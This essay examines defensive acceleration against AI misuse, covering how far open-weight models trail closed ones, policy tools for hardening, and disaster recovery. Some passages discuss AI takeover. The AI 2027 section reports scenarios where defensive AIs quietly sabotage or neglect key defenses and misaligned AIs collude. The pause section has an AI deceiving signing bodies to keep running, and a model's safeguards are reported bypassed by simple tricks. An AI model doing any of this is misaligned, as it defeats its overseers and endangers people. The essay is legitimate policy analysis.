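During the window, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest AI into security products, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the window. Developers can wait before releasing open versions of their most capable models, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that defensive work begins before they exist.

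Toner does not promise that this will be enough. Several threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare. The argument covers only misuse by people. Toner is less hopeful about AI takeover, because humanity has never dealt with machines more capable than itself.

The window may have opened some time ago for one biological danger. Toner judged in 2025 that AI could already, or would very soon, help novices create known pathogens. The United States has since weakened its defenses during this window by cutting its spending on genomic surveillance and canceling much of its mRNA vaccine work.

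### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best-documented window for hardening so far was in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected defenders early access. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment supports their view of what the model can do.

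Several groups have measured the lag by looking for the date when a closed model first matched an open one:

- For cyber abilities, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave the figure in the title for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two earlier models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
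- The US government's testing center, CAISI, rated one of those two models, GLM-5.2, about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall.
- For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, 177 days behind.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate. The lag also differs between abilities, and none of these estimates is specific to biology.

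A defender who starts work when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability can therefore expect to have three to ten months to prepare, and about half a year for cyberattacks. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally strong private models earlier. If they warned defenders then, the window would be longer. The danger keeps growing after an open model appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year.

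In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this advice to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep the ability to carry out such attacks from adversaries.

### What fits into half a year

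Half a year is long enough to update most phones and browsers, buy respirators for hospital staff and disconnect the most exposed industrial equipment, but far too short to install new processors, controllers or ventilation systems at normal replacement rates. Those projects have to begin years before anyone knows which ability they will have to defend against. This favors general barriers such as clean air and memory protection.

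Many barriers are also only as good as their slowest adopters. A virus keeps spreading through buildings with untreated air, however well other buildings filter theirs. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace at which AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that most of this happened without any decision by their hospitals. The argument is convincing for attacks, because one fast adopter can do the damage, but not for barriers that depend on slow adopters. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more obstacles in industry, where companies may have to build robots and refit factories, though it does not consider them insurmountable.

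### The exchange over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the darker of its two endings, neither company slows down, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities. Once nearly everyone is infected, it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

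Buterin replied in July 2025 with *My response to AI 2027*. He expects AI to develop more slowly than the scenario does, but he accepted its pace for the sake of argument. He objected that only the attacker seems to benefit from that pace. In the scenario, cancer and even aging are curable by 2029, yet people in 2030 are about as easy to infect as they are now. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by then, he argued, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. Routine sequencing would probably expose a quietly spreading disease, and even partly effective defenses might deter the attack.

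He admitted that these defenses do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. He considered both less alarming because neither could bring the sudden, total victory that the scenario describes. This is only partly reassuring for mirror life, since a slow catastrophe can still be irreversible if nobody finds a way to stop it.

The reply overcomes slow installation only if AI has already made construction very fast. Before that happens, AI might help someone design a pathogen while electricians are still fitting lamps one building at a time. That period, when misuse by people is the main concern, could be more dangerous for defenders than 2030 is in Buterin's version.

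### Three preconditions

Buterin named three conditions that his defenses depend on:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, including protection against diseases and drones, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

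He thought either outcome was possible for the first. Some countries have a national police command, while others have local forces. AI may lead governments to rebuild their security systems from scratch. They could each develop their own or, as he put it, get lazy and all depend on the software company Palantir.

On the second condition, which many pessimists treat as hopeless, Buterin expects defenders to win in cybersecurity eventually. The scenario features 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI, and he argued that if they could not write code free of the flaws that let an intruder take over a critical system, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reason to think secure code is possible, but it does not show that someone will install it before the attack. For the third condition, he relied on separate information systems and on personal AIs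 loyal to their users.

Kokotajlo answered in an annotated version of the essay on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that meeting the conditions could prevent a sudden, decisive strike, and admitted that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he did not think meeting them would save humanity in a longer war. Even if France's power grid withstood every hacking attempt, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the two largest economies in the world. Nobody in the darker ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal AIs that the third condition relies on would not exist.

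### Whose AI builds the defenses

The most damaging objection concerned the defenders' own AI. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that AI would develop all the defensive technology in the scenario, and that the best AIs would belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce a defense that threatened their plan, or produce a poor version of it. Demski doubted that more competition would solve this, because even thousands of companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

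Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people could catch this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI and human experts separately for the 50 most promising defenses. If the AI kept missing good ideas that the experts found, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. Some employees would become suspicious, but they could not prove enough to persuade the others.

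Lukas Finnveden observed that the outcome depends on how many people in the company are pressing for the defenses. Kokotajlo granted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. He had imagined leaders who trusted it, with a few worried employees below them. The test also requires human experts who can still recognize a good defense, which favors simple barriers regardless of their speed or cost. Anyone can check an air filter with a particle counter, but experts are much less likely to be able to judge a new vaccine that only the AI understands.

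The commenters also disagreed about how far behind the frontier defenders could be and still succeed. Kokotajlo thought that a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome. He would have been more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson answered that installing physical defenses and taking over the world would both take years, so six months should matter little.

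Davidson and Kokotajlo were measuring different things. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would allow five years of research at today's pace, enough for the leader to find a weapon or a weakness the defenders had never considered, but still only six months of construction. Davidson's point is therefore stronger for barriers that block many kinds of attack, and Kokotajlo's for defenses that have to anticipate a particular one.

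Having several AIs helps only if at least one takes the human side. Finnveden expected misaligned AIs to cooperate in overthrowing humanity and then divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would prefer a deal with humans, who could use their legal institutions to make promises credible, whereas AIs planning to break the law would have trouble trusting each other. A single defector could expose the rest. Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted that humans would offer enough, or that they could tell which AI was being honest once all of them were far more intelligent than people.

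Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, challenged the idea that defensive AI would stay ahead by asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. A related tool did exist, since researchers had already shown that AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. But few people who need it are likely to seek it out, which fits Yudkowsky's broader complaint that societies seldom put defenses in place beforehand.

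### Slowing AI to gain time

Buterin wrote in *My response to AI 2027* that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, because civilization would have more time to prepare. He does not think that better defenses make it safe to develop AI as fast as possible. Kokotajlo agreed that slower progress would leave more time for defensive technology. Both distrust the idea that a single leading AI project should win the race, and Kokotajlo wants international coordination to govern advanced AI development.

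In January 2025, Buterin set out a plan to address the criticism of d/acc he found most compelling, that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon for the defenses he wanted. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm. In case that was not enough, he also described how governments could prepare the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, and use it if nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe.

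Under Buterin's plan, every industrial AI chip would come with a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives three digital signatures each week. Three major international bodies would issue them, and at least one would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not switch off only one country's chips. Buterin wanted this partly because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and ordinary laws tend to exempt them. Home computers would not need the component. Having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the system to them.

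The plan would also take time to deploy, because only chips made after it starts would contain the component. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all of the growth came from chips with the component, those chips would make up 90 percent of the total after about 3.3 years and 99 percent after about 6.6. Governments would therefore have to agree on the system years before the emergency, or recall and modify existing hardware.

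A pause would also slow some defenders. They use the same industrial chips to find software flaws, write proofs and design vaccines. The signatures cannot exempt particular users, whether armies or vaccine laboratories. Defenders would have to share whatever computing power remained. The pause would help most with work that depends on people and factories, such as fitting air cleaners and updating old controllers.

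The three signatures also create a form of central control. An AI trying to keep running would have to persuade or deceive all three bodies, which is a strong safeguard. But any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and might use that power to demand concessions on other matters. This is in tension with d/acc's aim of not concentrating power, although the bodies could not single out an opponent.

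Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", because he expects anything possible on a supercomputer to be possible on a laptop about five years later. Adding a two-year pause to a six-month window would give defenders two and a half years. At normal replacement rates, that is long enough to replace about 60 percent of phones and 40 percent of servers, but only 17 percent of industrial controllers and 2.5 percent of buildings. Even with a pause, governments would have to pay to retrofit old buildings and equipment with defenses instead of waiting for owners to replace them.

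## Why markets underprovide hardening and what policy can do

Owners could choose a better-defended product each time they replace a ventilation system or a server. But most have little reason to pay extra for one, because much of the benefit would go to other people, or because they can't tell which product is better.

### A building owner's decision

Suppose cleaning an office building's air would cost the owner $10,000 and save them $4,000 in staff sick days. Other people would gain $30,000, including visitors and the families and fellow bus passengers whom the building's users would otherwise have infected. The owner declines because they would lose $6,000, even though society would gain $24,000 overall. They could perhaps charge visitors, but not strangers on a bus who never learn that they avoided an infection.

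A government could pay the owner $7,000, require clean air by law, or make the owner compensate people for the harm that clean air would have prevented. The table shows how each policy changes the outcome:

| Policy | Does the owner install it? | Owner | Everyone else | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $7,000 subsidy | Yes | +$1,000 | +$23,000 | +$24,000 |
| Mandate | Yes | −$6,000 | +$30,000 | +$24,000 |
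| Liability for all the harm | Yes | −$6,000 | +$30,000 | +$24,000 |
| Liability for a tenth of the harm | No | −$3,000 | +$3,000 | $0 |

Each policy has a weakness. Some subsidy money goes to owners who would have cleaned their air anyway. A mandate also covers a warehouse with two workers, where the same equipment might bring only $3,000 in total benefits. Liability lets the warehouse owner pay an occasional claim instead of installing the equipment, but few people can prove where they caught a virus. In this example, liability works only if victims recover more than 20 percent of the harm.

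The case for any of these policies also depends on how well the equipment works. If clean air brought only a quarter of the assumed benefits, or $8,500 per building, a mandate would make society $1,500 poorer for each building. The care home trials could not rule out an effect that small.

Protection against extinction is the extreme case, because almost all of its benefit goes to people other than the owner, many of them not yet born.

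### Security that buyers can't see

Suppose a secure camera costs $10 more to make than an insecure one, and buyers would pay $20 more for it. Buyers can't tell which camera is secure, because the two look the same and any manufacturer can print "secure" on the box. They therefore choose the cheaper one, and the company that spent the extra $10 loses sales until it stops making the secure camera. The economist George Akerlof described this process in the used-car market in 1970. The European Commission concluded in 2022 that a lack of clear security information was one of the main causes of damage from cyberattacks, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

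Better information would not help if the buyer had nothing to lose. In October 2016, attackers used roughly 100,000 hijacked cameras, video recorders and other devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. The devices kept working, and most of their owners probably never noticed the hijacking.

Software makers also rarely pay for the damage their mistakes cause, because their contracts limit what customers can claim. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. Delta sued, and in 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

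Open-source software has no customers to demand hardening. Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the internet depended on it. Companies could use the library without paying for its maintenance, so hardly any paid.

### Chips without software, and damages nobody can pay

CHERI processors, which block many memory errors, protect only software that developers have recompiled for them. Suppose 10,000 companies could each pay $100 extra for such a chip and avoid $300 in losses, once someone has spent $1 million adapting the software. In total, $2 million of spending would prevent $3 million in losses. But neither chip buyers nor software developers would have a reason to go first, because the chip would have no software and the adapted software would have no customers. If a government paid the $1 million, every company would have a reason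 to buy the chip. Britain similarly helped pay for Morello, the CHERI prototype, and for research on software to run on it.

The threat of lawsuits also deters a company less when the damage it could cause exceeds what it owns, and if the harm is extinction, no court will be left to award damages. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. Its shareholders have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

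### Standards for clean air

After discussions about Covid, the White House asked ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers, to write a national standard for reducing airborne infection. According to slides published by the Environmental Law Institute, the committee first met in February 2023 and had an approved text, Standard 241, 116 days later. For a classroom, the standard specifies 20 liters of clean air per second for each person. In a 200-cubic-meter classroom with 30 people, that amounts to nearly 11 equivalent air changes an hour, far more than the English care home filters supplied.

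Writing Standard 241 was faster than getting it adopted. ASHRAE (2023) announced it as "code enforceable", meaning that a city can copy it into its building rules, but ASHRAE repeated in a 2024 addendum that following its standards is "completely voluntary". American municipalities commonly adopt ASHRAE standards, according to Facilities Dive, but each has to decide for itself. In late 2023, ASHRAE still described federal adoption of Standard 241 as a possibility.

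A city that adopts the standard still has to decide when it applies. The requirements take effect in an "infection risk management mode", which local authorities can order when the risk of disease is high, according to Building Design+Construction. This spares owners the cost of running equipment at full power all year. But the mode would do nothing against a pathogen that spreads for months before anyone notices, unless the city left it on permanently.

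Building codes also mostly govern construction and major renovation. The Environmental Law Institute slides attribute lax maintenance to the lack of air quality rules for occupied buildings. Fire sprinklers suggest how far an established safety device can spread under building codes. *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) estimates that about 40 percent of American commercial buildings have them, after more than a century of use.

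### Europe's new rules for digital products

Because buyers can't easily see how secure a product is, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act keeps insecure products off the market. From December 11, 2027, new connected devices and software must meet basic security requirements to be sold in the EU. Manufacturers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Stack. The CE mark, which manufacturers already put on toys and appliances, will indicate that a product complies. According to the European Commission's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the mark will help customers make better-informed choices. But it shows only that a product meets the minimum, so it doesn't reward a company for going further, for example by using a CHERI chip.

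Part of the Act has applied since September 11, 2026, and requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines. A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and an initial assessment within 72 hours. For a flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. The reporting platform was running by mid-September (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). These reports improve detection and response, since manufacturers file them only after someone has used the flaw.

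The Act's hardening requirements are still a year away. Manufacturers may have little time to study the details, because the European Commission expects more technical standards on October 30, 2027, six weeks before the Act fully applies. Owners may also keep products they bought earlier, so an industrial controller sold just before the deadline could still be running in 2042.

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, makes it easier for people to sue. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* ("New Product Liability Law"), tells German consumers that the directive covers apps and AI systems and lets them claim for lost data. Victims do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can be liable even if a criminal exploited the flaw, or if the defect was a failure to supply security updates, and it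 can't use contract terms to exclude its liability.

The two laws reinforce each other. Courts presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act should make a victim's case much easier. Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Cheap AI bug-finding will probably weaken this defense, because a company will struggle to call a flaw undiscoverable if a widely available model finds it in an afternoon.

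However, the Directive excludes much of the damage that matters for d/acc. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. Delta could not have used it to recover the cost of canceled flights, and a water company could not use it to recover its losses from an attack. The Directive also exempts open-source software that volunteers supply for free. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable, which gives it a reason to help maintain projects like OpenSSL. Neither law has been in force long enough to show results.

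### Government purchases

A large buyer can create a market that small buyers can't. In 1962 the US military and space program bought nearly every integrated circuit produced, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to little more than $2, and private customers bought more than half of the circuits. Prices would probably have fallen without the government anyway, but its early orders let factories gain experience while the chips were too expensive for almost anyone else. CHERI chips are in a similar position, and an army or health service could order equipment that uses them.

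The US government tried and failed to spread a safer programming language. In 1991 Congress told the Defense Department to write its software in Ada, which prevents many of the errors that C allows. The department granted many exceptions, commercial programmers stayed with C, and the requirement ended in 1997. The government's chip purchases had helped manufacturers sell the same product to everyone else, whereas requiring Ada mostly cut the department off from the tools and programmers that other customers used. This difference favors CHERI over a mandatory new language, since most C programs need only small changes to run on it.

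An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet, as long as it meets an agreed standard. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children. Companies already had suitable vaccines in late development, so this case is better evidence that such commitments expand production than that they lead to inventions.

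A small company can also struggle to fund development when the buyer pays only on delivery. In 2004 the United States ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $877.5 million. VaxGen had to cover much of the development cost first and fell behind, and the government canceled the contract two years later. Purchase commitments are therefore safer for products that manufacturers already know how to make, such as reusable respirators, where the main obstacle is the lack of a customer before the emergency.

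Governments can also reward companies that do more than the law requires. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend tax credits, preference in government purchasing, and protection from some lawsuits for organizations with strong biosecurity safeguards, such as independent audits and screening of DNA orders. Protection from lawsuits is the riskiest of the three because it gives a company that has met the standard less reason to fix a danger the standard overlooks.

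### Insurance

Insurers have sometimes given customers a financial reason to harden. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company sold factory owners policies that included regular inspections, so experts looked for cracks before a boiler exploded. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, cyber insurers began to demand that customers use two-factor authentication. An insurer can check protections that the people buying them can't judge, and it loses money if it judges them badly.

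Insurance works when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers run the same software and one flaw could hit them all at once, the average payout is the same, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion.

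Insurers usually exclude such risks. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after NotPetya, a destructive Russian cyberattack in 2017, and spent years in court with insurers who called the attack an act of war. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude pandemics. Insurance can therefore pay for some everyday security, but insurers leave the largest disasters to governments.

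### Grants from Buterin and others

Some of d/acc's defenses depend on donations. Buterin and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India, put up $100 million for work that included ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light, according to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*. Buterin's Balvi fund gave the University of Maryland $9.4 million to study germicidal ultraviolet light. Blake, writing for the university, says the fund looks for projects that other funders consider too early or too unusual. BestColleges' *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego* reports a $15 million gift for an institute on airborne disease, on the condition that it make all its research public. Buterin has also committed about $43 million of his own money to open and verifiable software and hardware, according to ForkLog.

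Other donors fund similar work. Open Philanthropy lists grants of $3.43 million to SecureBio's detection project and $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria. The largest new effort is Intercept, a $500 million fund that Ransohoff and colleagues announced in June 2026. It will pay for air cleaning and for medicines that protect against many respiratory viruses at once, which they say have been a poor fit for both charities and investors. They estimate that ordinary respiratory illness costs the world about $600 billion a year in lost productivity, more than a thousand times Intercept's entire budget.

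Intercept combines the two approaches because neither is likely to reach everyone. Suppose a virus has a reproduction number of 3, and 60 percent of people take a medicine that prevents 90 percent of infections. The number falls to about 1.4, and the virus keeps spreading. To stop it, clean air has to cut the remaining transmission by 28 percent. If clean air reduces transmission fourfold in treated rooms, those rooms need to account for only about 37 percent of transmission, compared with 89 percent without the medicine. No such medicine exists yet, so the calculation is mainly an argument for paying to develop one.

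Buterin thinks d/acc particularly needs donations because it avoids central points of control, and companies often make money by controlling something. He helped develop quadratic funding, in which small donations determine how a larger fund is divided. The method adds up the square roots of all donations to a project and squares the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives $100. Projects with many supporters therefore get a large subsidy, although one person could get the same subsidy by splitting a donation among 100 fake accounts.

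He admits that quadratic funding became a popularity contest. Donors supported apps they could see and overlooked the obscure components those apps depend on, which is how OpenSSL ended up with so little funding. Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors judge only which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models predict the answers to the comparisons the jurors have no time to make, and the models that best match the jurors determine how the money is divided. This could direct money to neglected software, but someone still has to provide it.

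### Liability for hijacked equipment

In January 2025 Buterin suggested making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over in the course of causing a catastrophe. He had first considered users, who decide what an AI does but may be anonymous or too poor to pay. Developers and companies that offer AI services have more money, as owners of power stations, data centers and laboratories often do. His rule would give all these owners a reason to secure their equipment.

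The rule would also not depend on guessing which AI systems will be dangerous, because an owner who is liable for a hijacked laboratory has to worry about any model that could be used to hijack it, whatever it cost to train. Buterin contrasts this with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

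California already has a similar rule for power lines. Its courts can hold a utility responsible for fires that its equipment starts, even if the utility was not careless. After the fires of 2017 and 2018, Pacific Gas and Electric faced about $30 billion in claims and filed for bankruptcy. Victims settled for $13.5 billion, half of it in the company's shares. The company later promised to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, so liability probably led to hardening, but only after the disaster. It also began cutting off power to large areas in dry, windy weather. Owners of laboratories and water plants might likewise disconnect useful equipment to avoid lawsuits.

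An AI catastrophe could bankrupt far more defendants. If an AI used 100,000 home devices to cause $1 trillion in damage, an equal split would come to $10 million per device. No family could pay that, and no family could judge beforehand whether its camera was secure. Buterin himself warns against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits would keep small players from innovating. But if the law exempts small owners, an AI can hijack their equipment instead. Making manufacturers responsible for household devices, as the EU is starting to do, would be more sensible.

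Courts could reduce the insolvency problem by acting on smaller incidents. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages when an AI accident causes limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. If courts combined this proposal with Buterin's rule, a laboratory would pay heavily if an AI took over its equipment, even if the AI did little harm. Courts could enforce that penalty, whereas a catastrophe might destroy both the owners and the courts. The law could also require large operators to carry insurance, although no insurer would cover the full loss from a catastrophe.

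Neither change would apply to the armed forces, which worry Buterin most, because governments rarely let people sue them. A hijacked weapons system could do more damage than a hijacked office network, yet its owner would face the weakest legal pressure to secure it.

### Whether governments can do it

Governments neglect hardening for some of the same reasons as building owners. A politician who pays for filters gets little credit for an outbreak that never happens. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevents an estimated $15 of later damage.

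In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience requires many people to cooperate. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and someone has to warn schools, hospitals and power companies and help them prepare. They think American government is bad at this because decades of added procedures have given too many people the power to block a decision. Restricting AI companies looks easier, since a president can sometimes do it alone. It is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

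This explanation is also an objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's own strategy. If resilience has failed so far because it needs many competent actors, it may keep failing for that reason. When a program needs ten agencies and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing its part, the chance that all ten do so is only 35 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that better policymaking will be hard, but they warn that governments that don't invest in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective controls on AI.

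They also reply, with good reason, that the alternative of keeping AI models from spreading would require at least as much competence as nuclear nonproliferation. That took an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is hard to make. A single cheaper way to train AI models could undo the effort to contain them. Resilience can fail in one place and still succeed in another. For example, a hospital that secures its network protects its patients even if the next town does nothing.

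The reply is weaker for defenses that work only when nearly everyone adopts them, such as clean air and DNA order screening. These are also among the most important defenses against irrecoverable harm. Governments with little capacity should therefore look for decisions that one body can make for many others. Card networks moved millions of American shops to chip cards by changing who paid for counterfeit-card fraud, and the Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell digital products in the EU. No single body can do this for clean air, so someone has to persuade cities and building owners one at a time.

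## Recovery measures kept in defense-first strategies

D/acc aims first to make attacks fail, but it also includes recovery measures. Buterin's 2024 talk *The d/acc Vision* lists physical resilience among the program's themes. In his 2023 essay, he recommends tools that let people live comfortably without long international supply chains, and he thinks attackers would have little use for them. Satellite internet, solar panels and batteries help with this, as would the local vaccine production he wants.

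*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) objects that a small group can use solar panels but only a large one can manufacture them. Panels often last 25 years, but batteries and the electronics that connect them commonly fail after 10 or 15. A town with its own solar power therefore has perhaps a decade to find someone who can make replacements. That is long enough to outlast a war or pandemic that disrupts trade for a few years, but it does not make the town self-sufficient.

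### Backups and rebuilt computer systems

A backup restores files, but an organization also needs clean machines to put them on and a record of who may log in. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its network to the NotPetya attack in 2017 and reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The recovery nearly failed because the attack had wiped every copy of the database of users and their permissions except one in Ghana, where a power cut had already taken the office offline.

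Backups may also contain the intruder's tools. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an intruder hides in its network for 90, every backup is contaminated, and restoring one lets the intruder back in. The Nextgov commentary recommends restoring systems in an isolated environment and finding out where the attack began, because attackers can otherwise encrypt everything again the next day. The company can also reinstall its programs from the original suppliers and restore only its data from the backups.

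### Restarting a power grid

Most large power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and fans, so they can't start when the grid is down. Operators have to perform a "black start", beginning with the few plants that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric dams. Each of these powers a small, isolated section of the grid, called an island. Operators then bring more plants into each island and join the islands together.

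Spain and Portugal needed a black start on April 28, 2025, after their grids collapsed at 12:33. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. By 15:30 Spain had eight separate grid islands running. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last supplies were restored about 17 hours after the collapse, in a region of nearly 60 million people.

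The recovery was fast, but conditions were favorable. The equipment was largely intact, the rest of Europe still had power, and nobody was attacking. Even so, heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of the plants meant to start without outside power failed to start. The engineering site Digital Substation describes mandatory tests every three years as critical.

In November 2018, DARPA tested a much harder restart on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island. Defense One (2018) describes a seven-day exercise whose scenario was a cyberattack that had cut off power across the country for weeks. According to CyberScoop, two mock utilities had to restart a real, isolated grid from a generator, substation by substation, while the attacks continued. The organizers wanted to find the limits of DARPA's new recovery tools, and E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start'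 technology to the test* quotes the program manager on deliberately setting the teams back when they made progress.

The teams struggled most with knowing what to trust. According to the meter company Landis+Gyr's magazine, they spent a day investigating an anomaly that turned out to be a false alarm, and crews went out and flipped the switches by hand because they could not be sure the computers were clean. DARPA aimed to restore power within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*, but an exercise on one small island can't show that a national grid would meet that goal. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* notes that nobody has had to attempt such a recovery for real.

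### Food without sunlight or industry

Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years after a nuclear war. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, modeled an extreme case with 150 million tonnes of soot. If food trade stopped and nobody adapted, the world could feed only 15 percent of its people at 2,100 kilocalories a day. The table shows how far various measures would raise that share:

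| Measures (each row adds to the one above) | No food trade between countries | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and less grain for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing, with people fed before animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The resilient foods are cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In the best case the world could feed everyone, but Rivers and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound because the model leaves out continued fighting, hoarding and damage to infrastructure.

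Keeping trade open raises the share from 68 to 109 percent when every other measure is in place. This complicates d/acc's preference for local production, which is valuable as a fallback but cannot replace trade for countries where little will grow. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* that many countries would lose 50 to 100 percent of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. Agreements to keep exporting would therefore be as important as new foods, and governments would have to reach those agreements before a catastrophe.

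In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) tested the crop models behind such estimates under these conditions for the first time, by growing staple crops in dim, cool chambers. Wheat yielded about 60 percent of today's global average under simulated tropical conditions, but under temperate conditions its stems collapsed under their own weight, so harvesting machines would miss much of the grain. The models had not predicted this collapse, though the experiment used only a few pots.

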